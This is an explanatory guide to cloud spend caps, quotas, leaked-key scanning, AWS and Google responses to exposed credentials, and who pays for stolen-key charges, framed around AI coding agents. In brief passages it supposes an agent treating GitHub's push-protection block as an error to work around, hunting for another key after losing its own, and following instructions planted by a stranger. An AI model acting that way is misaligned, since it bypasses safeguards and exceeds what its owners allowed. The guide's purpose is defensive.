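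Running out of an allowance can also break a working service. *Cloudflare Spend Limits for a Workers Fleet* (Dubey, 2026) describes five websites that shared one account at Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites and runs small programs for them. In October 2026 the account used up its free allowance for resizing images, and image requests on the sites began to fail.

After an experience like that, people ask for generous quotas, and AWS itself tells customers to request increases before they need them. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to limit unused quota, but this is easy to forget because unused quota costs nothing until a thief uses it. The simplest remedy is to give each increase an end date and put the date in a calendar. If the 40-server test takes one afternoon, the quota should be back at 10 the next day. On AWS, that may mean asking the support team to lower it, or running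 the test in a separate account and closing the account afterwards.

### Budget alerts

A budget alert is a message the provider sends when spending passes an amount the owner has chosen, but it doesn't stop the spending. AWS acknowledges that its ordinary alerts arrive after the account has passed the threshold, and that relying on a person to act adds more delay.

Budget alerts also rely on figures that may be hours old. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a December 2026 guide from the consultancy Convective. If the updates come every eight hours, a thief with 1,000 vCPUs in each of 17 regions could spend about $5,200 between updates. The same wait would cost the owner of the Irish test account about $3. Alerts are therefore still useful in an account with low quotas, because a thief can spend little before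 one arrives.

### Spending caps

A spending cap stops a service when charges reach a set amount. For years the large providers mostly didn't offer one to paying customers. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that caps are now necessary because coding agents make it so easy to start things that cost money. He wants caps on by default, with a clear checkbox to opt out. He accepts that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000.

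Several providers introduced caps in 2026, although none of the new ones covers every customer and every service.

| Provider | Cap | Does it stop ordinary servers? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Monthly, per project | Yes | A limited number of customers |
| Google Cloud | Monthly, per service in a project | No | Customers who buy directly from Google |
| Azure | The credit included with the account | Yes | Free accounts and some subscriptions with credit |
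| Cloudflare | Monthly, per product | Covers only two products for running small programs | Pay-as-you-go customers, in beta |

AWS announced its spend limit on September 16. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. A customer can set limits on up to ten projects, and each limit must be at least $20, or more if AWS expects the project to spend more. AWS describes the limit as a ceiling on the project's costs before tax. Its rules for restarting a paused project refer to "usage that was not charged", which suggests AWS absorbs at least some of any overrun. Convective's claim that AWS sells no hard limit is therefore out of date, although it still holds for customers who can't get the new system yet.

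AWS also offers gentler controls that take effect before the project reaches its limit. One blocks new resources about seven days before AWS expects the money to run out. This suits an agent that overspends slowly, but a thief can use up a month's budget in an afternoon, which leaves AWS far less than seven days to act.

The AWS limit can also cause data loss, because AWS permanently deletes the project's data if nobody responds within 90 days of the pause. AWS recommends spend limits for experiments and test environments, and for live services only if a short interruption is acceptable. The limit therefore suits most agents' test accounts, as long as somebody reads the warning emails.

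According to PPC Land (2026), Google introduced monthly caps in March, starting with its Gemini models, seven months after a billing error left some developers with bills of more than $70,000 for services they hadn't used. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced a public test of wider caps in July. Google released the finished version in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

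Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that a customer can cap: two that provide AI models and two that run customers' code on request. Ordinary servers aren't among them, so a thief could mine on those without triggering a cap. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) adds that Google's service for running container clusters isn't covered either. Google's caps are therefore much more useful against inference theft than against mining.

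Google says a cap on AI services takes effect within minutes, but the customer still pays for any usage that goes through in that time. The caps reset on the first day of each month, and Google automatically restores the service. A thief who reaches the cap on January 31 can start again on February 1 if the key still works, so the customer could pay for two full caps in two days.

Azure's older cap works differently. It stops a free account's servers when the account's $200 of credit runs out, as Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* explains. Upgrading to pay-as-you-go removes the limit, and Microsoft's *Change the Azure spending limit*, an older help page, confirms that pay-as-you-go subscriptions can't have one. An agent that does regular paid work on Azure will usually need quotas and alerts instead.

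A cap works best together with a low quota. If the cap takes an hour to act, a thief with 17,000 vCPUs can run up about $650 in charges, while a thief with 10 can run up 39 cents. In the Irish example, a thief using the full quota would take more than five days to reach a $50 limit.

A spend cap, like a quota, won't stop someone who can remove it. On AWS, only a project's owners can change the limit, so the agent shouldn't be an owner. On Google Cloud, anyone with permission to configure spend caps can lift one that has stopped a service, and the cap then won't stop the service again that month unless somebody raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps, so an agent shouldn't have permission to configure caps or move the project.

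## Detecting a leaked key and cutting it off

Quotas and spending caps limit the damage a stolen key can do, but they don't reveal that a key has leaked. In published tests with keys posted on GitHub, AWS restricted the keys within two minutes, before their owners had done anything. A key that leaks elsewhere can keep working for years, and an agent's key can leak in many places that no provider searches.

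### How secret scanning works

A provider that joins GitHub's scanning program gives GitHub a pattern for each type of credential it issues. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends that credentials start with a fixed prefix and contain a checksum, which is a few characters calculated from the rest. A random string is unlikely to have the right checksum, so a scanner can ignore strings whose checksums are wrong.

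GitHub compares every new public commit with these patterns. It also checks other public text, such as comments, wikis and packages on npm, a library of JavaScript code. An AWS key has two parts, and according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the pair triggers an alert only if both parts are in the same file.

When GitHub finds a match, it sends the provider the string, its type and usually the web address where it appeared. The provider checks whether the credential works, then decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or just contact the owner. GitHub advises providers to treat everything it reports as compromised.

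The provider has to check each match because many strings that fit a pattern aren't working keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) used similar patterns to search about 10 million websites. They found 1,515 apparent AWS keys, of which 283 worked, and 1.9 million apparent GitHub tokens, of which only 119 worked. The GitHub pattern fits many harmless 40-character strings. A provider that acted on every match would mostly bother people who hadn't leaked anything.

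In March 2023, Hercz published a key on purpose to time AWS's response, and reported the results in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*. AWS attached its quarantine policy 67 seconds after he uploaded the key. Thirteen seconds later, a stranger's software began using the key to look around the account. AWS's warning email arrived 36 seconds after that, too late for an owner acting on it to prevent the stranger's first use of the key.

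Hercz suspects the stranger was malicious, but it may have been a security company, like most of the visitors in Pack's test. The requests failed, though the quarantine may not have been the reason. In the log entry Hercz published, AWS refused the request because the key lacked the necessary permission. He had only ever allowed it to list the files in one storage folder. These narrow permissions protected the account from the start, while the quarantine took 67 seconds. In Unit 42's EleKtra-Leak test, the first request came within five minutes, also after the quarantine.

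### From warning emails to automatic blocking

AWS was already looking for its customers' keys on GitHub in January 2014, when it emailed Mogull. In the email, which he reproduced on Securosis, AWS warned that it would suspend his account unless he removed the key and stopped the servers by January 11. By April AWS was searching app stores too. *Amazon Web Services Combing Third Parties for Credentials* (Mimoso, 2014) describes a developer who received a warning about a key inside his Android app on Google Play.

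At that time GitHub scanned only for its own login tokens, if it scanned at all. GitHub (2018) explains that its first scanner could find only one type of string, and that searching separately for each provider's pattern would have been too slow. It solved this with Hyperscan, an Intel program that searches for many patterns in one pass. GitHub tested the new scanner with cloud providers from April 2018 and opened it as a public trial that October.

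By August 2019 AWS was one of the partners, and GitHub had sent providers a billion possible credentials, according to Hutchings (2019). That figure includes false alarms, and the providers didn't tell GitHub how many of the credentials were real. Warnings now came much faster than Mogull's, which had taken days. In adamj.eu's *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked*, the organiser of a programming workshop describes how a participant accidentally published one of the workshop's keys in 2019. AWS phoned the organiser within minutes, but he didn't answer because he was listening to a talk and didn't recognise the number. The key could do little except update the participant's copy of the workshop's application, and the organiser had already removed the workshop's resources.

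A scanner that checks code after publication always leaves a secret exposed for a short time. GitHub's push protection avoids this by checking code before publication and refusing any upload that contains a recognised secret. GitHub began a trial in April 2022, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub’s new push protection changes*. In February 2024 it turned the protection on by default for uploads to public repositories, as GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced. GitHub had found more than a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year.

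Users can still override a block or switch the protection off in their settings. The CISA contractor had switched it off before publishing the agency's AWS keys, according to Krebs on Security. Anyone who lets an agent publish code should leave the protection on and allow only a person to override it. Otherwise an agent trying to finish a task may treat the block as another error to work around.

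Push protection also depends on GitHub having a pattern for the secret. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and cites them as an example of the delay before protection covers a new provider. GitHub keeps adding patterns. In *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (July 2026), it added keys for VolcEngine, a Chinese cloud provider, to those it blocks by default.

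The same announcement describes a monitoring service that tells large companies about leaks in public repositories, including ones the company doesn't own. It links a leak to a company if the committer belongs to the company's GitHub organisation or used an email address at its domain. An agent that commits under an unrelated name and address could therefore leak a company's key without the company hearing about it. Giving the agent a company email address for its commits would let the service make the link, at no cost.

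### What AWS's quarantine stops

The quarantine policy is a list of actions that AWS forbids to a user whose key it believes is exposed. The current one is version 3, which AWS (2024) created on August 21, 2024. It covers most of what the thieves in the earlier cases did:

- starting servers, including spot instances, and creating container clusters
- buying reserved instances and other long-term commitments
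- creating users, roles and keys, or changing anyone's permissions
- running AI models on Bedrock, or accepting the terms that give access to them
- reading, deleting or exposing files in S3, and looking through the account's log

A quarantined key can still do anything the quarantine doesn't block, if its user has permission. AWS chose this over disabling the key because a customer's live systems may depend on it and could go offline. In *How AWS responds to exposed credentials*, AWS says it wants to prevent misuse while letting customers keep managing their existing resources.

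Some running systems will fail anyway. A program that uses the exposed key to read files from S3 can't read them under version 3 of the policy. An agent that starts test servers or calls models on Bedrock will be refused, which may be the first thing its owner notices. The policy also forbids the user to disable or delete keys, so an emergency script that uses the agent's own key to disable that key will fail. The script needs a separate administrator's credential.

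The list has grown as thieves found new uses for stolen keys. Hercz's copy of version 2, from 2023, has 60 entries, and version 3 now has 99, including all of the original 60. Most of the growth came on October 2, 2024, when AWS added about 29 actions. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) matches many of them to known thefts. Five concern Bedrock and were added after Sysdig's reports of inference theft earlier that year. Others concern services for building websites, testing code and running containers. Thieves in an operation called AMBERSQUID had used these services for mining because owners seldom watch them.

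Clark works for Sysdig, which discovered both kinds of theft, so he has reason to stress the connection, but the dates fit it. The October additions came about a year after Sysdig published its findings on AMBERSQUID in September 2023, and about five months after it described inference theft. AWS last edited version 3 on March 16, 2026, and doesn't say what it changed. Some of the roughly ten entries that the October additions don't account for may date from that edit.

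A list of forbidden actions can't cover abuse that nobody has seen yet, and the key may also give access to things that matter more to the owner than a mining bill. The quarantine gives the owner some time, which they should use to disable the key.

### Google Cloud disables the key

Google Cloud goes further and disables leaked service account keys by default. Programs there often use a service account, an identity for software instead of a person, which can have a long-term key. *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024) announced that from June 16, 2024, Google would disable such keys when it found them in public repositories or similar places. This applied to existing and new customers unless they opted out. Datadog's *Google Cloud exposed service account key* confirms that Google does this and describes an alarm for the resulting log entry.

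Google also worried about breaking live systems, and gave customers about a month to decide whether to opt out. A customer who opts out still gets a warning about a leaked key, but Google normally leaves the key active unless someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. An administrator may have opted out in 2024 to protect an old system, so anyone who gives an agent a service account key should check the setting first.

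| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to an exposed key | AWS forbids a list of actions | Google disables it, by default |
| What a thief can still do | Anything permitted and not on the list | Nothing with that key |
| Risk to the owner's systems | Some functions stop | Everything that uses the key stops |

Google's default suits most agents better, because an agent that loses its key during a coding task can usually wait until the next morning, whereas a website can't. An AWS customer can get nearly the same result by writing a small program that receives AWS's machine-readable notice of each exposed key and disables the key at once. If the notice is mistaken, the agent loses some time. An owner whose agent runs a service that people depend on will have to weigh that interruption more carefully.

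### Keys that keep working for years

Automatic responses help only if a scanner finds the key, and even then the owner still has to replace it. When GitGuardian retested secrets from 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and a little over 64% still worked a year later. Fewer than one in ten of the working secrets stopped working during that year, so an owner who hasn't replaced a key after two years or more probably won't.

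Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys leaked over the previous four years still worked when the company retested them on August 10, 2026. The typical working key was five years old. Of the working keys that Truffle Security could trace to businesses, 526 were root keys and 242 had administrator rights. A thief with any of these 768 keys could have taken over a company's account. The owner can't narrow a root key's permissions, so the only safe response is to delete it.

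Truffle Security sells a secret scanner and published these figures to launch a new feature of it. Both companies counted only keys that worked when they first found them, so they would have missed any key that AWS or the owner had dealt with within minutes. The 88% therefore means that a leaked key that still works after the first response can keep working for a very long time, but not that owners ignore 88% of leaks.

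AWS had quarantined at least 929 of the working keys and warned their owners. In 112 cases the warning was at least three years old. The quarantined keys still worked for anything the quarantine policy doesn't forbid. The number of quarantined keys may be much higher, because Truffle Security could read the policies of only 1,157 of the 7,590 users whose keys it tested. For the other users, it is unclear whether AWS noticed the leak.

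Most of these accounts were barely used. Among those whose spending Truffle Security could see with the leaked key, the median for July 2026 was three cents. Their owners had probably tried AWS once and forgotten about it. But a thief can use up an idle account's quotas as easily as a busy one's, and nobody is likely to be watching the idle one. Only 9.5% of the accounts whose budgets Truffle Security could read had any budget alert.

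A key can also stay public after its owner deletes it from GitHub, if someone has already copied the code into a dataset. The largest source in Truffle Security's data was Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, where the company found 8,482 working AWS keys in public datasets. Many of these datasets are collections of public code for training AI models.

Scanning the source code can also miss a key that only appears in the finished website. Demir and colleagues checked websites as a browser would load them. In 62% of the cases where a key was in JavaScript, it was only in the bundled files generated from the source code just before publishing. The build process can insert a key from a private settings file, which an earlier scan of the code would miss. Someone who has an agent build and publish a website should therefore scan the published pages as well as the code. The 283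 working AWS keys appeared on 4,693 websites, largely because websites load scripts from each other. On average, the keys in the study had been public for 12 months. About half of the credentials disappeared from the websites within two weeks after the researchers contacted the owners.

The CISA leak lasted six months even though a scanner had found it. GitGuardian sent nine automatic warnings that nobody answered, according to a follow-up report by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). GitGuardian researcher Guillaume Valadon then tried several other routes, including a CISA page for reporting software flaws, and finally went to the journalist Brian Krebs. CISA responded quickly to Krebs, and GitHub soon took the repository offline, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. CISA said its many connections with other systems had made replacing the keys slower than it expected. Its plan for security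 incidents hadn't covered GitHub or cloud services.

CISA says, based on its logs, that nobody used the credentials outside its own systems. But Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, told Krebs that he had confirmed the AWS keys worked by using them to log in to three accounts. CISA may have left out tests by researchers it knew about. Otherwise, its logs don't include the activity of at least one outsider.

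### Why an agent's key is harder to watch

GitHub's scanner checks public content on GitHub and npm, so it can't find keys in an agent's saved transcripts, a company's chat messages or a private dashboard. METR's stolen key never appeared in public code, and METR took three weeks to notice the theft. Among GitGuardian's customers, about 28% of incidents started outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and these were more likely to be critical. GitGuardian thinks its count of secrets on the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack was too low, partly because the malicious packages didn't search the folders where agents keep their notes.

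The owner has to scan these places. TruffleHog, for example, can search a folder of transcripts for AWS keys. It is best to scan a transcript before sending it to a monitoring service or a colleague.

An alarm in the cloud account can catch a theft that scanners missed, but agents make alarms for unusual requests, like GuardDuty's, less reliable. An agent may have good reasons to start servers on Monday, list everything in the account on Tuesday and test its own permissions on Wednesday. It can also send hundreds of requests in a few minutes. If the owner gets an alert every time, they will soon stop reading the alerts.

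| Sign in the logs | Does normal agent work cause it? | How to make it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| New servers | Often | Compare them with the agent's own record of its work |
| Dry runs and refused requests | Sometimes | Tell the agent what it may do, so it has less need to test |
| A burst of requests | Often | Use it only together with another sign |
| Requests from an unfamiliar network | Rarely, if it runs in one place | Send all its traffic through one fixed address |
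| Activity in an unused region | Rarely | Forbid other regions and set an alarm for refused requests |
| Traffic to a mining pool | No | Turn on network monitoring for every server |
| New users, keys or permissions | No, if its role forbids them | Set an alarm for every attempt |

A request from an unfamiliar network address is probably the most useful sign that a thief has copied an agent's key. A person might log in from home, a hotel and a phone on the same day, but an agent on one server has no reason to connect from anywhere else. The operator can send the agent's traffic through a fixed address and have AWS refuse the key from all others. An alarm on refused requests then shows that someone has copied the key, even though the thief couldn't use it.

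A key's identifier also shows its type: according to the AWS guide to GuardDuty, identifiers for long-term keys start with AKIA and those for temporary credentials start with ASIA. If an agent works only through a role, all its requests should carry an ASIA identifier, so a new AKIA key in the agent's account is worth investigating. Somebody must have created it for another purpose.

Neither sign helps if the thief controls the agent or its server, because the requests come from the right address with the right credential. The owner then has to look at what the requests do. If AWS's log contains a request to start a server and the agent's record doesn't, either someone else used the credential or the record is incomplete. If both contain the request, the owner should check whether the task called for it, since a stranger may have given the agent the instruction. A thief who controls the agent's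 server can also alter the agent's record, so it is safer to store a copy elsewhere.

Mining traffic is still good evidence in such a case, as it was for Darktrace, because an agent that tests software has no reason to contact a mining pool. Inference theft produces no mining traffic, so a spending limit at the broker is a better protection against it.

### What to do, in order

Someone who suspects a leak often can't tell at first whether a thief or the agent started the unfamiliar servers. The first steps are the same either way, so they don't need to find out before acting.

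1. Disable the key, using a different administrator's credential. Then block the temporary credentials that someone may have created with it. If the agent uses a role and has no long-term key, block the role.
2. Stop the agent, but keep its server's disk and its transcripts. An agent that suddenly loses its key may look for another one to finish its task.
3. Check every region for servers, containers and scaling groups, including regions the agent never uses. Copy the disk of at least one suspicious server before deleting anything.
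4. Shut down the scaling groups, turn off termination protection on the remaining servers and delete them.
5. Look for new users, keys, roles and programs that outsiders can call, and remove them.
6. Save the rest of the evidence: the account's log, the agent's transcripts, the times and regions of the servers, and the disk images they started from.
7. Find out how the key leaked, fix that, and only then give the agent a new credential.

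It is easy to forget to block the temporary credentials. Kruse explains that replacing an exposed key doesn't cancel temporary credentials a thief has already obtained with it, and that some can last up to 36 hours. The owner can delete the user, or add a rule that rejects every temporary credential issued before a certain time. For a role, the owner can add a rule that denies everything. If a thief has used several roles, as in the Sysdig case, the owner has to block each one.

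Kruse recommends disabling a key before deleting it, because the owner can turn it back on if something important breaks. But AWS told Mogull in a 2014 email that it wouldn't accept a key that was only disabled, and it asked Hercz to delete the key and reply to its support case before it would restore full access. AWS also tells customers not to remove the quarantine policy themselves.

If new servers keep appearing after the owner has disabled the key and stopped the agent, the cause is probably a scaling group launching replacements or someone with another way in. The billing page can show services the owner forgot to check. Mogull used it this way and could quickly tell that nothing else was wrong, because he knew exactly what he normally ran in the account. If an agent has its own account, its owner can likewise know what normally runs there and quickly notice anything else.

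Mogull finished in 45 minutes, but he deleted the servers without noting which disk image they had started from, so he could no longer trace the image. Writing down each server's details before deleting it takes a minute or two, and the extra running time costs little even for GPU servers.

Fixing the leak comes before replacing the key, because a thief may still be reading the place where the old key was, as in the RAGFlow break-ins. The replacement should be a temporary credential wherever the service allows it, as AWS recommends.

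An owner can find out how long all this takes by disabling the agent's key at a quiet time, before any leak. If nothing else breaks and the agent is running again within an hour, the emergency procedure probably works. If other systems fail, they were sharing the key, and it is better to learn that before a thief has it. If a thief were running 1,000 vCPUs in each of 17 regions, a delay as long as CISA's 48 hours would add about $31,400 to the owner's bill.

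## Who pays for charges run up with a stolen key

Under AWS's contract, the account owner has to pay for whatever a thief does with the key, and Google takes much the same position. In practice, AWS forgave all five bills described earlier from 2013 to 2015. Recent bills for AI models are often much larger, and some owners have spent months asking for a refund. It makes sense to ask for a refund, but not to rely on getting one.

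### Liability in the contracts

AWS's Customer Agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. The only exception is for activity that AWS caused by breaking the agreement, so it is little help to a customer who published their own key.

The agreement also caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to the customer's bill. Someone who spent $60 in a year and then leaked a key could owe AWS $50,000, while AWS's liability to them would normally be capped at $60. Customers can't withhold payment over a claim against AWS, and AWS may charge 1.5% interest a month on late payments, or $750 a month on that bill.

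Google's terms seem similar. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a clause in May 2026 that makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account. In 2019 Google Cloud already held customers responsible for the security of their credentials and for any use of their accounts.

Microsoft's terms are less explicit about who pays for what a thief uses. A 2019 Azure agreement still on Microsoft's website requires customers to keep their credentials confidential and report any misuse promptly, but that clause doesn't mention payment. A newer Microsoft agreement, in a copy posted by a reseller, makes customers responsible for controlling their users' access and for any use that breaks the agreement. Microsoft could argue that this includes a thief's use, but the wording doesn't settle it. The 2019 agreement also caps each side's liability and, unlike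 AWS's terms, doesn't exempt the customer's bill from the cap. A customer could try to use that cap to limit what it owes for a thief's charges, though Microsoft would probably reply that a fee for services isn't damages.

When a customer buys Azure through a reseller, Microsoft holds the reseller financially responsible for fraud in the customer's account. Whether the reseller can then collect the money from the customer depends on the contract between them.

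### The early refunds

AWS emailed Mogull in January 2014 and warned him that publishing his key violated the Customer Agreement. It then contacted him again and reversed the $500 in charges, although he hadn't asked. He had accepted full responsibility and expected to pay.

*Dev put AWS keys on Github. Then BAD THINGS happened* reports that Amazon refunded Hoffman's $2,375 "as it had for others". It puts Chadwick's bill at $3,493, slightly more than CoinDesk's figure. The five forgiven bills, including Hellyer's and Carlo's, total less than $19,000.

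The readers who replied to Mogull on Securosis are a slightly broader sample. One wrote that Amazon had refunded them but didn't give the amount. Another hadn't logged in to their account for months when someone started around 100 servers in it, leaving a bill of about $3,500. Amazon had told this reader it would reverse the charges. The other readers who reported bills, of up to $50,000, all wrote before they knew the outcome.

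These cases can't show how often AWS refuses. People who get a quick refund may never write about it, while those who don't may post in several places to get attention. Publicity may also change the result. Mogull was a well-known security analyst, and one of his readers guessed that his public confession had helped. Neither Microsoft's rules for resellers nor Google's mining program, described below, includes figures for refused requests. Some customers of both AWS and Google have reported getting only part of their money back.

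### The Gemini bills of 2026

In February 2026 someone used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314.44 in charges over two days. The key belonged to a company of three developers in Mexico, who normally spent about $180 a month. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that most of the usage came from two Gemini 3 Pro models, one for text and one for images. The developers deleted the exposed keys, switched off access to Gemini, asked Google for help and reported the theft to the FBI.

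A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. This is part of the "shared responsibility model", in which the provider protects its infrastructure and the customer protects the keys. The developers denied knowingly exposing the key, and how the thief got it is unclear. They feared that paying even a third of the bill, about $27,400, could bankrupt them. Google had not adjusted the bill as of March 5, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), and it is unclear whether it did so later.

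Another case from that spring ended better for the customer. Rod Danan runs Prentus, which helps people prepare for job interviews and was spending less than $50 a month on Google Maps. In March he received an email about a $3,000 charge. While he was looking for the cause, Google charged another $5,000, and the total reached $10,138 before he shut the key down. Almost all of it was for making videos and images, which his product doesn't do. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud and refused him a refund. After the article appeared in The Register, Google reimbursed him and the other customer who had spoken on the record.

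Danan had a stronger argument than most owners because he had followed Google's instructions. For years Google told customers to put their Maps keys in the public code of their websites, where the keys could do little harm. About three years ago it began letting the same keys call Gemini, according to Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which warned about this in February. A published key could therefore become dangerous without its owner doing anything.

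Spending limits and other safeguards didn't always help either. One customer told Johnson they had a cap that should have stopped any bill above $250. Google can automatically raise such a cap to $100,000 once an account is over a month old and has spent $1,000 in total, and it said it would keep this policy. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert but already owed $15,400, because Google's billing figures lagged behind actual usage. A Japanese company had about $128,000 in unauthorised charges even though it had restricted access by network address.

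Several other customers have described unresolved disputes on Google's developer forum. These are one-sided accounts, and Google may have settled some of them since.

| Owner | Charges | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mogull, 2014 | $500 | AWS reversed them without a request |
| Hoffman, 2015 | $2,375 | AWS refunded them |
| Chadwick, 2013 | $3,420 | AWS forgave them |
| Hellyer, 2014 | $5,994 | AWS forgave them |
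| Carlo, 2015 | $6,500 | AWS forgave them |
| Danan, 2026 | $10,138 | Google refused, then paid after press coverage |
| Company in Mexico, 2026 | $82,314 | No adjustment by March 5 |

The table shows that the familiar stories of AWS's generosity involve small bills for servers, so we can infer little from them about how a provider will treat an $80,000 bill for AI models. The table doesn't show that Google is stricter than AWS, because it compares different companies, years and services.

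### Google's written promise on mining

Google offers some customers refunds for mining charges under published rules, so they don't have to depend on its goodwill. It launched the program on June 8, 2023, and said it was confident enough in its ability to detect mining to offer the refunds, as Weiss (2023) reported in Fortune. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the approach puts its own "skin in the game".

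As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* requires customers to have the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring service. They must also already be following Google's best practices for detecting mining. Google provides a script that checks whether the recommended settings are in place.

The program covers unauthorised mining that Google failed to detect on ordinary Linux servers. It doesn't cover Windows servers, Kubernetes clusters, services that run code on request, or anything else on Google Cloud, so it wouldn't have paid any of the Gemini bills. A customer can receive at most $1 million in any 12 months. Google pays in credits, which have no cash value and expire after a year.

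The credits cover only charges incurred between the start of the attack and Google's first warning. Suppose a thief's servers cost $100 an hour and run for 30 hours, and Google sends its first warning after ten. The owner can claim $1,000 of the $3,000 bill but still owes the other $2,000, even if they were asleep when the warning arrived.

Under this rule, an owner can lose the right to claim before any mining begins, because "Account Has Leaked Credentials" is one of the warnings that count. If Google finds the key on GitHub and sends that warning, and the thief starts mining an hour later, the owner can't claim anything. The program is more useful when a key leaks somewhere Google doesn't search.

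The customer must also file the claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so someone who first notices the mining on a monthly bill may already be too late. Google can change or end the program with 30 days' notice.

Microsoft has a written procedure too, but only resellers can use it, and Microsoft decides each case at its discretion.

| | Google's mining program | Microsoft's credit for resellers |
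|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Customers with the Premium or Enterprise tier | The reseller, once per customer |
| What it covers | Undetected mining on Linux servers | Charges after a verified account compromise |
| Most it pays | $1 million in credits in 12 months | The first 30 days of charges |
| Deadline | 30 days after the attack began | 60 days after the first fraudulent use |
| Required beforehand | Google's best practices | A second login check for all the reseller's administrators |

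Microsoft's deadline also runs from the thief's first use, regardless of when anyone discovers it.

### Should providers forgive these bills?

Forgiving a bill costs the provider less than the amount billed. The price of a server includes the provider's profit, and if the server would otherwise have been idle, the thief used little more than electricity. This is less true of scarce hardware, such as the newest graphics processors, because the thief may have displaced a paying customer.

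Refunds also help providers keep customers. One of Mogull's readers wrote that Amazon's habit of reversing charges made them comfortable trusting the company. But this argument gets weaker as the bill grows. At $50 a month, Danan would have needed about 17 years to spend $10,138 with Google, and the company in Mexico, at its own rate of spending, would have needed 38 years to spend $82,314. For customers like these, a better argument is that the provider may never collect the money, and if the bill bankrupts a small company, the provider loses the customer too.

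The provider is also better placed to stop the theft, because it can see the use as it happens, while the owner often sees a delayed total. One of the Mexican developers argued that a jump from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days is obvious abuse, and that the provider should stop and ask. A reader of Maruccia's article replied that a prototype going live can look the same. That is a good reason not to cut off every customer whose use rises suddenly, but a provider could ask for confirmation before letting a small account spend hundreds of times its usual amount. A provider that must pay part of the loss has more reason to build such a check.

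The main argument against forgiving the charges is moral hazard: owners who expect a refund have less reason to guard their keys. This probably has little effect on leaks, since Mogull and Hellyer didn't know they were publishing their keys. It could have more effect on precautions that people put off, such as narrow permissions and billing alerts, both of which Mogull had put off. He turned on the alerts and began restricting the key while he still expected to pay the bill himself, so his case doesn't show whether a refund makes owners less careful.

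Providers also have to worry about false claims. A customer could use the service, report a theft and ask for the money back. A customer who did this with mining would gain little, because the coins are worth only about 2% of the bill. With AI models, a dishonest customer could keep $1,000 worth of output or sell the access for perhaps half that. This may be one reason Google looks harder at Gemini claims, though Google hasn't said so.

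A conditional refund seems better than an automatic one or none at all. Microsoft requires a second login check and limits each customer to one request, and both rules give owners a reason to be careful. Google's requirements do too, although a deadline of 30 days from the start of an attack is harsh for someone who didn't know about it.

### When the provider is reselling the model

A provider may find it harder to forgive charges for another company's model. When AWS sells access to Anthropic's Claude, it presumably has to pay Anthropic for the use. To forgive the customer's charges, AWS would then have to bear that cost or ask Anthropic to give up its share. AWS's agreement allows for separate terms and fees for other companies' content, but it doesn't show how the two companies would divide a loss from theft.

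The published cases don't confirm that this makes a difference. Google makes Gemini, so it didn't need another company's agreement to refund Danan, but it still refused at first. The METR theft doesn't help answer the question, because METR got its credits for free and had no bill to dispute. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, points out that others might not have been so lucky. Nobody has published a comparison of refunds for a provider's own models and for those it resells.

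There is better evidence of trouble when the customer buys cloud services through a reseller. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer describes charges from a 2018 Maps key. The customer's reseller, IPLAN, said it could no longer hold back the invoice because Google had already taken the money from IPLAN's credit line. A refund would then have to go from Google to IPLAN, and then to the customer. It is worth asking who decides on refunds, and whether the reseller will wait for payment during a dispute, before giving an agent a key from a reseller.

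### When the agent makes the purchase

AWS's agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account. The customer therefore pays whether a thief runs up charges with a stolen key or an agent buys the wrong thing with a key the customer gave it.

The agreement mentions "agents", along with employees and contractors, but in a contract the word normally means people or companies that act for someone else. Another clause treats anything the customer permits a "person or entity" to do as the customer's own action. Whether an AI agent is an entity is debatable, but AWS could rely on the clause about all activity under the account instead.

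The law points the same way, although the clearest examples are older than today's agents. In the US, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form contracts for the people who use them, even if nobody reviews what the programs do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault at the exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program.

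In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither *Moffatt* nor *Quoine* was about a cloud bill, and the program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, unlike an AI model. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a court would make the owner pay for an agent's mistaken order. The provider usually can't tell that the order is a mistake.
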